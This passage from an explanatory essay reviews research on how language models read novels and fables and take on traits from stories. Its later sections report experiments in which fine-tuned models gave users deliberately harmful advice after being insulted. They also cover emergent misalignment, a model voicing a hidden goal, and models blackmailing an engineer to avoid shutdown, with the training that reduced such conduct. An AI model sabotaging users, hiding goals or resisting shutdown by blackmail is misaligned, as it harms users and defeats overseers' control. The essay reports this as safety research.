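The leading models covered the novels about as fully as people did. Human summaries skipped 22% of chapters, GPT-5.4's skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24%, while those of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, skipped 43%. Human writers spread their sentences fairly evenly across the book, but most of the models wrote more about the end. On a scale where 0 is the first page and 1 is the last, summary sentences matched the novel at an average position of 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are close, but GPT-5.4's summaries had a noticeable spike in sentences about the final stretch of the book.

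Hicke and colleagues ran each model both with the full text and with only the title and author. With the text, the models skipped 27% of chapters, compared with 42% without it, and far fewer of their sentences matched no chapter. So they were using the text and not just their memory of the book. But the text also made them favour endings more, moving the average position of a match from 0.53 to about 0.57.

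To look for a cause, the researchers examined attention in one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier part of a text influences the next word. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, a chapter that the sentence described got the most weight 86% or 95% of the time, depending on the prompt. In *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figures were 25% and 33%. Qwen seems to focus on the wrong chapter more often in long books, though four novels and one small model can't show whether GPT-5.4 does the same.

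Giving extra space to the ending can make sense, because endings often settle what earlier events meant. Wikipedia's editors also follow guidelines on plot summaries and may not be typical readers. The emphasis on endings matters more if a system keeps only the summary, since much of a character's change happens in the middle of a novel.

### Contradiction or change

To notice that a character has changed, a reader has to compare what the character does now with what they were like before. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories, most taken from psychologists' research on reading. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one version and has never worried about her diet in the other. In both, she then orders a cheeseburger and fries.

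Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters rated each story's coherence on a seven-point scale. Llama 3.1 70B separated the versions best, by 1.66 points. Four of the six separated them by less than one point.

Yet the models' internal numbers contained signs of the problem. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these numbers. Right after the cheeseburger, probes could tell the two versions apart 80% to 96% of the time. By the end of the story, this had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

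The models were more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to people acting out of character. Human readers spent about the same time on the crucial sentence in both kinds of story. A likely reason for this difference is that the models had learned in training that deserts are dry, but could learn only from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

Another version of the story explains the cheeseburger. Mary's friend Joan had overheard people discussing a different vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so the order is surprising but consistent. Probes could hardly distinguish this version from the contradictory one, with accuracies between 41% and 64%, where chance is 50%. The models may therefore have been registering surprise rather than contradiction. In a novel, a vegetarian might order a cheeseburger because the author made a mistake,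 because the narrator was wrong about her, or because her convictions are weakening.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested stronger models on plot holes, using human-written stories altered so that later events contradicted something established earlier. Leading models of early 2025 struggled to spot the flaws however long they reasoned, and did much worse on longer stories. The rate of detected plot holes was also more than 50% higher in summaries written by models than in the human originals, and more than twice as high in stories the models generated.

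Unlike the decline with length, the cheeseburger and plot-hole failures have not been tested on current models. De Langis and colleagues tested no commercial models because they needed access to the models' internal numbers, and the plot-hole results are more than a year old. It would be surprising, though, if the best models of late 2026 missed Mary's cheeseburger.

### Missing a change of character

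Elizabeth Bennet refuses Darcy in chapter 34 and accepts him in chapter 58, and Austen presents both decisions as right because the characters change in between. Darcy learns to be respectful to people he had looked down on, and Elizabeth learns how unfair she has been to him. A reader who treats characters as fixed would have to call one of the decisions a mistake, or conclude that the novel has no consistent view of whom to marry.

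A reader who remembered mainly the ending could draw a worse lesson, that a man who has been refused should keep asking. Darcy does ask again, but only after he has changed and has reason to think Elizabeth has too, and he promises to drop the subject for good if she hasn't. Elizabeth's early verdicts on people cause a similar problem. They are some of the funniest lines in the book, and for about twenty chapters nothing forces her to doubt them. A system that collected her habits as examples of good conduct, but missed her later shame about them, would learn to trust first impressions.

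A model can also see growth in a character that isn't there. Protagonists change more in AI-generated stories than in human ones, so a model might well expect Huck to conclude that slavery is wrong. Huck never reaches that conclusion in the novel, and Twain leaves it to his readers.

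## From the lesson of a story to a rule of conduct

A careful reader of *Pride and Prejudice* can see that Elizabeth was right both to refuse Darcy and to accept him later. To apply that judgment beyond these two characters, the reader has to turn it into a general rule, perhaps that a bad opinion of someone should change when their conduct does. Austen never states such a rule, but authors of simpler stories often do, and a few mark each action as good or bad.

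### Four kinds of story

| Story | What the text provides | What the learner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A comic about a good child and a bad child | A verdict on every action | What else counts as the same kind of action |
| A fable with a stated moral | A general lesson | How the lesson follows from the events, and where else it holds |
| A fable without one | A few events and a clear outcome | The lesson too |
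| A novel | Hundreds of actions, seen from several points of view | Whom to believe, which events matter, what the book approves of, and which of several lessons to draw |

Even with the comic, a learner has to work out which general rule an example illustrates. Suppose the good child finishes his chores before he plays. The lesson could be to help around the house, to keep promises or to put work before pleasure, and a learner who picks the first will have no rule that covers homework.

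In the fable of the wolf and the crane, a wolf has a bone stuck in his throat and promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane puts her head into his mouth and pulls the bone out with her beak. When she asks for the reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, since she got her head back unharmed. The traditional moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." A reader given only the events might instead conclude that one should ask for payment in advance, or keep away from wolves.

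### Learning from Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus and Gallant* is a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* about two boys who face the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so readers can tell from the boy's name whether an action is meant to be right or wrong.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to identify which boy a sentence described. The team included Riedl and Harrison, who had needed specially written stories for Quixote. This time they took 1,387 sentences from comics published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners had changed. They labelled each sentence with the boy's name, then replaced the names in the text with pronouns so that the program would have to classify the sentences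 by behaviour. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

The best classifier, a version of BERT, the small language model that Roland and So later trained on fiction, labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. Twenty people given sentences from the comic labelled 81.8% correctly. These scores don't show that BERT was better at judging behaviour, because it had trained on hundreds of sentences from the same comic and the people hadn't. The researchers had also prompted the people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which isn't quite the same as whether it is wrong.

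Frazier and colleagues then tried the classifiers on two other kinds of story. The first came from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plot ideas for writers, in which a man might forge a friend's name to escape his debts. The second came from summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Five people labelled each event as acceptable or not.

| Method | Comic | *Plotto*, no further training | *Plotto*, further training | Science fiction, no further training | Science fiction, further training |
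|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8% | 74.1% | 83.8% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, a similar model | 84.6% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 83.9% |
| Always giving the commoner label | about 51% | about 74% | about 74% | about 63% | about 63% |

The last row, which follows from other figures in the paper, makes the transfer look weaker. BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* is no better than giving every event the same label, though BERT did identify some events with the rarer label. XLNet's 73.1% on science fiction is a modest gain. Both models did much better after training on some labelled events from the new material, but someone has to provide those labels.

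These were also the easier cases, because Frazier and colleagues kept only the *Plotto* events on which at least four of the five people agreed, and only the science fiction events on which all five did. That removed about four in ten of the events they had selected. The classifier also classified each sentence by itself, so it couldn't distinguish between a thief taking money from a drawer and the owner doing the same. The researchers acknowledge that it learned American norms.

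### Agents guided by the comic

A classifier only sorts descriptions. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, tested whether one trained on the comic could improve an agent's conduct. Like Quixote, their agents learned by trial and error to earn rewards, here in three small text games. The classifier gave each action a score *N* for being acceptable and a score *B* for being unacceptable. The researchers built three agents that used these scores differently:

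- The first received the game's reward multiplied by *N*.
- The second received the game's reward multiplied by (*N* − *B*).
- The third received the ordinary reward, but before each move it multiplied its preference for every available action by (*N* − *B*), which changed their ranking.

A fourth agent ignored the classifier.

| Game | The conflict | Agent without the classifier | Agents with it |
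|---|---|---|---|
| Playground: get ready for a match | None, since helping teammates is optional and costs nothing | Learned not to bother helping | The first and third chose considerate actions about 40% of the time |
| Superhero: stop a bank robbery | Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than persuading them | Preferred the violent route | The first and second almost always took the peaceful route, the third usually did |
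| Clerk: find and stamp forms at a post office | Each time the clerk helps someone, one form stops earning a reward | Learned not to help | Only the third kept helping, and it earned about 40% of the best score |

The formulas may explain why the first two agents stopped helping at the post office. The game gave no reward for helping, and multiplying zero by a high score still gives zero. The third agent could favour a kind action that the game didn't reward, because the classifier acted directly on its choices.

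The classifier's scores were less sensible than the agents' behaviour suggests. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action for the classifier to read, and these are some of the average scores:

| Action | Acceptable (*N*) | Unacceptable (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
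| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them, and rated walking south below beating an informant. Wording also affected how the second agent behaved in the superhero game. When Al Nahian and colleagues ran it with one set of descriptions at a time, it strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third. So the experiment is good evidence that a classifier can steer an agent, but not that this classifier had learned much about right and wrong.

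### Naming the principle

A label of "good" or "bad" comes without a reason, so it is hard to know what else the label covers. The following year, much the same team addressed this in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022). They had crowd workers write down which social principle each comic upheld or broke, then sorted the answers into 13 groups, including politeness, respect, patience and cleanliness. They ended up with 772 labelled comics.

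They trained a small model to predict the principle from the comic's words, a written description of the picture, and whether the character followed or broke the principle. Its first choice was right 32.3% of the time, and the right principle was among its top three 52.9% of the time. When the model was also given the picture itself, its first choice was right 27.1% of the time.

People did worse. Their first choice was correct 13.9% of the time, and their top three included the correct principle 36.9% of the time. Random guessing would get about 8% and 23%. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model had trained on 617 of the comics and was tested on 155 others, while the people judged only 13 comics, one for each principle. None of the 25 people who judged the cleanliness comic put cleanliness first, which may have more to do with that comic than with people's ability.

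The low scores probably come more from overlap between the principles than from confusion about the comics. A boy who lets his grandmother finish a long story before he asks to go out could be showing patience, politeness or respect. Which one a learner picks matters because they can call for different actions. If the grandmother starts insulting a neighbour, a learner that picked politeness might conclude that the boy should keep quiet, while one that picked respect might conclude that he should object out of respect for the neighbour.

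### Putting the moral into words

Language models can write a story's moral in their own words, without needing a list of principles. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) defined a moral as a general lesson that the narrator wants to teach the audience about the world. They collected 144 texts averaging about 840 words: folktales, news articles, personal stories from Reddit, and summaries of books, films and television. GPT-4 first summarized each text and identified its main characters and topic, then stated the moral in a sentence.

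For each text, three crowd workers chose the most and least fitting of three morals, one written by GPT-4 and two by students. A majority chose GPT-4's moral as the most fitting for 68% of texts, compared with about 26% expected by chance, and as the least fitting for only 11%.

This shows that people found GPT-4's morals suitable, not that they found them correct. Hobson and colleagues noted that the workers seemed to favour more explicit morals, and GPT-4 also tended to fit two themes into one sentence. The students' answers differed a great deal from one another. In one folktale, a king doubts four men accused of stealing a camel, is won over by how observant they are, and makes them ministers. One student drew a lesson for kings, that good leadership pays off, while another drew a lesson for people who want to work for them, that intelligence will be rewarded.

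Some morals of stories aren't about right and wrong. A student who read about a budget dispute in Congress concluded that your own team can turn against you. That may be useful, but a machine that treated such lessons as human values would mostly learn to be wary.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) repeated the exercise in 14 languages, using plot summaries of one novel from each language and 588 morals collected from readers. Readers again preferred the morals written by leading models, here GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those morals varied much less between languages than the readers' did and drew on a narrower set of values. Although the prompt told each model to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country, GPT-4o's Arabic and Czech morals for an Egyptian novel were nearly the same sentence about truth, freedom and courage. An Italian reader thought the same novel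 was about finding meaning in one's passions.

The researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-written. This could have made people seem more different from the models, but putting the discarded answers back didn't change the results. Readers' culture doesn't explain most of the variety in the morals they wrote either. Two people who read a story in the same language wrote morals only very slightly more alike than two who read it in different languages.

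Wu and Piper use the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to show what a single moral can leave out. In the fable, a hard-working ant refuses to share his food with a hungry grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. These lessons lead to opposite judgments of the ant, so a machine that recorded only the first would have no basis for criticizing his refusal.

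### Tempting wrong morals

If several morals can be right, a fairer test is whether a model rejects the ones that are clearly wrong. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) offers five possible morals for each of 709 fables, many of them by Aesop. The four wrong morals were meant to catch particular kinds of careless reading. The table shows how often three models chose each kind. The examples are the options for the fable of the wolf and the crane, matched to the categories by their wording.

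| Moral | Likely example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | Expect no reward for serving the wicked | 84.8% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| From another fable with similar characters | Nothing is more valuable than liberty | 2.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| From another fable, with this fable's character traits added | Unity is good, and "ungrateful" dissension is bad | 2.2% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
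| Written from the character traits alone | Gratitude can turn pain into promise | 3.7% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| Written from the opening alone | Desperation can turn foes into allies | 6.8% | 8.1% | 21.7% |

All three models erred most often by choosing the moral based on the story's opening. That moral fits the story only until the crane asks for her reward, so a reader who chose it would learn to repeat the crane's mistake of trusting desperate enemies.

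The larger models did well when the right answer was on the list, but they were bad at noticing when it wasn't. When the researchers replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", GPT-4o scored highest, at 30.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.3%, slightly worse than guessing. In another version of the test, the models judged each moral separately as true or false. Claude accepted 92% of the correct morals but also about a fifth of the wrong ones. The models' answers in the two versions sometimes contradicted each other. Of the wrong morals that Claude chose over "None of the other options", it rejected 38% as false when judging them separately. For GPT-4o the figure was 21%.

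Marcuzzo and colleagues also added empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" to the beginning and end of a fable, and offered a wrong moral that matched them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.7%. This weakness is forgivable, because writers of fables usually put the lesson at the end, and a reader who trusts the author will assume that a closing sentence matters.

These models have all since been replaced, and they had probably been trained on many of the fables along with their morals. Swapping the animals for similar ones lowered GPT-4o's score by only about two points, so it wasn't just matching animals to morals, but a fable is still easy to recognize when a jackal replaces the fox. Five people checked the questions, and the researchers replaced traditional morals that expressed outdated values with new ones they wrote themselves. This meant they had to decide which values were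 outdated before they could test whether a model had found the right ones.

### Deciding when a moral applies

Suppose a model has correctly named the moral of "The Wolf and the Crane," and a plumber then asks it for advice. A landlord with a burst pipe has offered him double his usual rate, payable when the job is done, but two other plumbers say this landlord never paid them.

The plumber hasn't mentioned fables, so to apply the moral, the model has to identify the relevant similarities between the landlord and the wolf. Both are in trouble, both promise an unusually good reward, and both can easily refuse to pay once the trouble is over. The landlord has also left two people unpaid, which is some evidence that he'll do it again, though owning property or being in a hurry doesn't make him wicked.

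The model must also turn a prediction into advice. "Expect no reward" is consistent with refusing the job, doing it as a favour or asking for the money first. Asking for the money first is probably best here, but it wouldn't have helped the crane much, because the wolf could still have bitten it after paying.

A system can just as easily apply the moral too widely. A nurse who treats a wounded robber is literally serving the wicked, but the hospital pays her, and she doesn't treat patients for a reward from them. A customer who can't pay because he has lost his job isn't wicked. A system that stored the moral as a sentence and looked for matching words would get both cases wrong.

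*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this step matters, using 483 questions whose answers should respect the norms of a particular culture. For example, an answer to a question about sunscreen may also need to mention suitable clothing. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, included an expected norm in 52.4% of its answers. When a search gave it three similar norms from a collection, the figure fell slightly, to about 50%. When a larger model first wrote down which norms applied to the question, the figure rose to 76.8%.

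The failed search doesn't prove that a collection of norms is useless, because this one may have lacked the norms that some questions needed. Even without special training, the larger model raised the figure to 72.7%, so most of the benefit came from having a more capable model work out what was relevant before the small one answered.

### When morals conflict

In another fable attributed to Aesop, Androcles, a runaway slave, pulls a thorn from a lion's paw. When he is later thrown to the same lion, it refuses to hurt him. Androcles and the crane do almost the same thing, but the lessons of their stories are nearly opposite. A learner who knows both has to decide whether whoever it is dealing with is more like the wolf or the lion, and what to do if it can't tell.

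Sometimes two lessons apply, and the learner has to decide which is more important. If water from the burst pipe is pouring into the flat below, where an old woman lives, the plumber has a strong reason to stop it whether or not the landlord pays. He can still follow the fable by turning off the water now, expecting nothing for it, and asking for a deposit before he replaces the pipe. But the learner can't tell from the fable or its moral that an old woman's home matters more than an unpaid bill.

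In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind had a language model extract conflicts between two duties from four classic novels and write each one in formal logic. A program then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The logic could express that the duties conflicted, but not that preventing serious harm might outweigh keeping a promise. The researchers left the model they were training to judge which duty mattered more.

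The model, a small one called Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and learned to produce more of the kind it preferred. After training, it was more decisive on ambiguous moral questions from another test, where changing the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its score on the fables in MORABLES fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also still tended to side with whoever was telling the story. When given each side's account of the same quarrel, it agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, about as often as before.

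Training on invented dilemmas had much the same effects, so the novels didn't cause them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had rewarded good arguments, and a model can argue well for either duty. They trained one small model, and a larger one might judge its own arguments better. A novel could in principle have taught the model something about weighing duties, because novelists often show what follows when a character puts one duty first, but the training used the conflicts from the books without their resolutions.

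### Knowing the rule and following it

The plumber may work all this out and still do the job without a deposit, because he hates haggling or wants to keep the customer. He knows the fable's advice but isn't disposed to follow it.

Al Nahian's post office game shows the same gap in machines. All three guided agents got their information about norms from one classifier, which on average rated helping people as acceptable. But its ratings affected their choices differently, and two of the agents hardly ever helped anyone while the third kept helping.

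Frazier and colleagues warned that anyone could swap the comic's labels and train a classifier that favours Goofus. Reversing the finished classifier's scores would also make an agent seek out bad behaviour, using the same knowledge that had helped it behave well.

Tests like MORABLES therefore measure only a model's knowledge. To measure how it tends to act, a researcher could have it run the plumber's bookings, reward it for every job it accepts, and see whether it requests a deposit from the landlord when nobody has mentioned the fable. An agent might do so without being able to explain why, just as Quixote's agent paid for its medicine without a concept of theft as wrong.

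A language model needs to know the rules to imitate either boy in the comic. Goofus consistently breaks them, so the model can't predict what he will do next unless it has learned what he is supposed to do. A model that can write both boys well knows a good deal about manners, but that knowledge doesn't determine which boy it will act like when it is given real tasks.

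## How models take on traits from stories they are trained on

The stories a model trains on can affect how it behaves when a user gives it a real task, even if it can write both Goofus and Gallant. Training on a story adjusts the model's parameters to make that story's words more likely. This can also change how the model behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with stories, even if nobody asks it what the story means. The argument against learning values from literature leaves out this effect, because its second premise is that a machine has to interpret a story to get any values from it.

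*Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 paper from the research group Truthful AI, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, neither of them its developer's latest model, take on traits from stories. The researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of generated stories about people, then tested them in ordinary conversations.

### Helpful until insulted

In every story in the first experiment, one person asks another for help with something ordinary, such as planning a trip. Usually both stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly turns abusive, and the helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers made three training sets of 6,000 stories each, with 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories.

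Each training example was a short request for a story, followed by the story. The assistant was therefore trained to write about people giving advice, but never to give advice itself.

In the test, another model played a user who wanted advice on subjects missing from the stories, such as insulin doses and mortgages. In half the conversations, the user insulted the assistant partway through. GPT-4.1 gave rude users harmful advice in 0.3% of conversations before training, and in 0.9% after training on polite stories alone. When 100 sabotage stories were included, fewer than 2% of the total, the rate rose to 16%, though the model never gave harmful advice to users who stayed polite. In one conversation, an assistant gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user became rude.

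Some of this could be the models simply backing down. A user who swears at safe advice seems to be rejecting it, and an agreeable assistant may drop it. Kimi sometimes did this without being trained on any sabotage stories. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4.1 a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one case, a user who once had a serious reaction to naproxen asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. After an insult, the model trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the situation, while the model trained on 100 almost never did. Training on many sabotage stories can evidently teach the behaviour, but the result for 100 stories depends on the looser test.

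### A dislike that nobody states

The second experiment is closer to literature, because the stories only imply the trait. In one set, the helpers dislike working on spreadsheets and like comforting people, and in another the reverse is true. They give good advice on both and never state their preferences, which only the narration shows. When Shan asks Reese for help with a spreadsheet, Reese says "Absolutely", but only after Reese's "fingers paused mid-keystroke". Two other models checked the stories so that the researchers could remove any that stated the preference outright.

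After training on 4,000 stories, Kimi K2.6 was given pairs of tasks and had to choose one from each pair. The table shows how likely it was to choose the first task in each.

| Stories used in training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helpers show no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
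| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Kimi can't have copied its answers from the helpers' words, since they never said which task they preferred. The second pair of tasks doesn't appear in the stories. The liking for spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, but the dislike hardly did. The researchers also found the basic effect with GPT-4.1, and with Latin and botany in place of the original tasks.

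This result only partly undermines the second premise. Kimi's choices changed even though nobody asked it to interpret Reese's pause, so it didn't have to put the pause's implication into words. But something in the network must have registered that implication, or the stories could not have shifted Kimi's choices in the right direction.

### Which characters have the most influence

To find out which characters' traits an assistant takes on, the researchers wrote stories in which two types of character react differently to being told not to do something. Helpful characters start talking about bees, and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers trained Kimi on 4,000 stories about each type. In ordinary conversations, it showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier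 to learn. When they replaced the dismissive characters with polite people asking for help, Kimi showed the helpful characters' quirk about 30% of the time and the polite people's quirk about 20%.

An assistant takes on more traits from characters who resemble it, which is called the affinity effect. When instructions placed before the conversation made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' quirk instead of its usual one. The model had learned both quirks, and its current role determined which one it showed.

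Small details in a story can affect which characters' traits a model takes on. GPT-4.1 was trained on stories that were identical except for university names on clothes, cups and diplomas. Although the researchers had never told it that it had a degree, it showed the quirk of helpers from places like Yale 49.6% of the time, and that of helpers from less famous universities 21.7% of the time.

Training on stories also changed the model's beliefs. In another set of stories, characters debated whether to put future generations or people alive today first. When the characters from elite universities defended future generations, GPT-4.1 took that side in 54.8% of its answers to open questions, compared with 21.1% when they defended people alive today and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. The results were less clear when GPT-4.1 had to choose between pairs of charities.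 It chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% after training on debates with randomly assigned universities, so training on the stories at all had more effect than which side the characters from elite universities defended.

If the affinity effect held for novels, it would give the wrong characters more influence. Huck, an unschooled boy who lies constantly, might well influence an assistant less than a courteous, well-educated adviser with terrible opinions.

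These stories are very different from novels, however. They average 500 to 1,000 words, and the researchers say they aren't meant to resemble typical fiction, since they are very short and have no clear plot. The university objects appear five to eight times per story, more often than a human author would mention them. Stories are also only a small part of a model's usual training data. Simple quirks survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data. But in a model with only pretraining, the characters had much less influence when the stories were mixed with pretraining-style text.

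### The assistant as a character

In February, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave a possible reason why a story about Reese could affect an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate all kinds of people and characters because it has to predict what they will do next. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue that story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Users are mostly talking to that character.

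On this view, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly puts flaws into code is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is just following instructions, and the training does much less damage. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

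They also point to an answer from Claude Opus 4. Researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal, and Claude continued that the goal was "making paperclips". It is hard to see how Claude's later training could have encouraged that. A much more likely source is the many stories about AI takeover in which a machine's goal is to make paperclips.

Story imprinting supports the idea that models represent people in stories and the Assistant in overlapping ways. But *Story Imprinting* argues that its results also complicate the persona selection model, because a third-person story about a helper isn't direct evidence about the Assistant, and no familiar kind of person starts talking about bees on hearing "don't". The paper suggests a simpler process, in which the network's internal state after a user insults the assistant resembles its state after someone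 insults a helpful character, so the model continues the conversation the way the stories continued. In early trials, stories about AIs had little more influence than stories about people.

The evidence from emergent misalignment is also disputed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict how malicious a model's answers would be from how closely the question resembled the training data, as measured by the original model's internal numbers. They conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their own explanation is. Their explanation is still a useful way to think about stories, but it isn't settled.

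### What novels already contribute

If assistants get some of their traits from characters in their pretraining data, then novels have influenced them since the first GPT, although developers did not choose those novels for their moral content.

Roland and So trained two small BERT models, one only on Wikipedia and the other partly on novels. When tested on Wikipedia articles, the model trained partly on novels correctly predicted 63% of hidden words, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia-only model. But it did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "eyes". The difference was more obvious in the sentences the models generated. The Wikipedia-only model produced sentences about parliamentary elections and ice hockey semi-finals. About half of the other model's sentences included dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did.

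Training on novels helped a great deal with one passage in which a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realizes he wants to argue. Reese's fingers show reluctance in the same way. Fiction is full of such signs, so it may be where models learn to connect them with what people want.

Nearly all the passages where novels helped most also come from a turning point or climax, such as a fight, a reunion or the discovery of a clue. Novels show people at their most dramatic, so a model that relies on them in an unfamiliar situation may predict drama there too.

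### Stories written to improve an assistant

Anthropic thinks something like this happened to Claude. In tests from 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was going to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now think that Claude's safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so when a test required the model to act on its own, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

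Kutasov and colleagues reduced such misconduct by training a model on better stories. A language model wrote these stories, which are plainly fictional and show an AI acting according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The main experiment used about 12,000 of them. None was specifically about blackmail, and many were about everyday events such as a difficult conversation. The narration describes the AI's reasoning and feelings as it sets boundaries, for example, or deals with self-criticism. Adding the stories to other documents about the constitution reduced misconduct to between about a third and three quarters of its level with the documents alone. A large mixture of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

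That is a big improvement, but 19% is still a high rate of blackmail. The researchers treat the stories as one part of safety training and say they don't know why the stories work. The focus on psychological health may be important, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

Models seem to learn good behavior better when the examples they are trained on include reasons for it. When the researchers trained Claude on examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its values. Stories can supply such explanations through narration, but human authors often leave them out, so the success of Anthropic's stories doesn't show that subtler fiction would work as well.

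In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried something similar from the beginning of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs behaving well or badly. These documents included science fiction passages, film plots, news articles and research papers. The models then chose between a good and a bad action for an AI in a difficult situation. The table shows how often they chose the bad one.

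| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% isn't much evidence that bad examples corrupt a model. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, especially as it extended to situations the documents didn't cover. After every model went through the same further training, the one trained on good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up choosing it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be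 easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it.

Fiction was only one ingredient here, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

### Adding a commentary

Another approach adds a reader's comments to the original text without changing it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents used in pretraining. These included every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections average 53 tokens and discuss the preceding text in light of a written constitution. The model being trained learns to predict both the documents and the reflections. Later training on conversations connects the voice of the reflections with the assistant.

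The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained on reflections throughout pretraining followed the constitution best, and they chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. Adding reflections only near the end of pretraining made models harder to trick into helping with harmful requests but didn't improve their choices in the dilemmas. The benefits shrank when the later conversations weren't in the same voice as the reflections.

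This is a bit like reading with a teacher who stops to say what is wrong with a passage. The commentator has to work out the moral judgment instead of the model in training. If the commentator took Swift's narrator seriously, it would pass that mistake on to the model. Minder and colleagues also showed the commentator only the text before each reflection, so in the first part of *Pride and Prejudice*, before Wickham's lies are revealed, it could easily praise him for his honesty.

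Anthropic's constitution avoids this difficulty by stating values directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the aim is for Claude to reason about values in situations nobody foresaw, not just follow guardrails.

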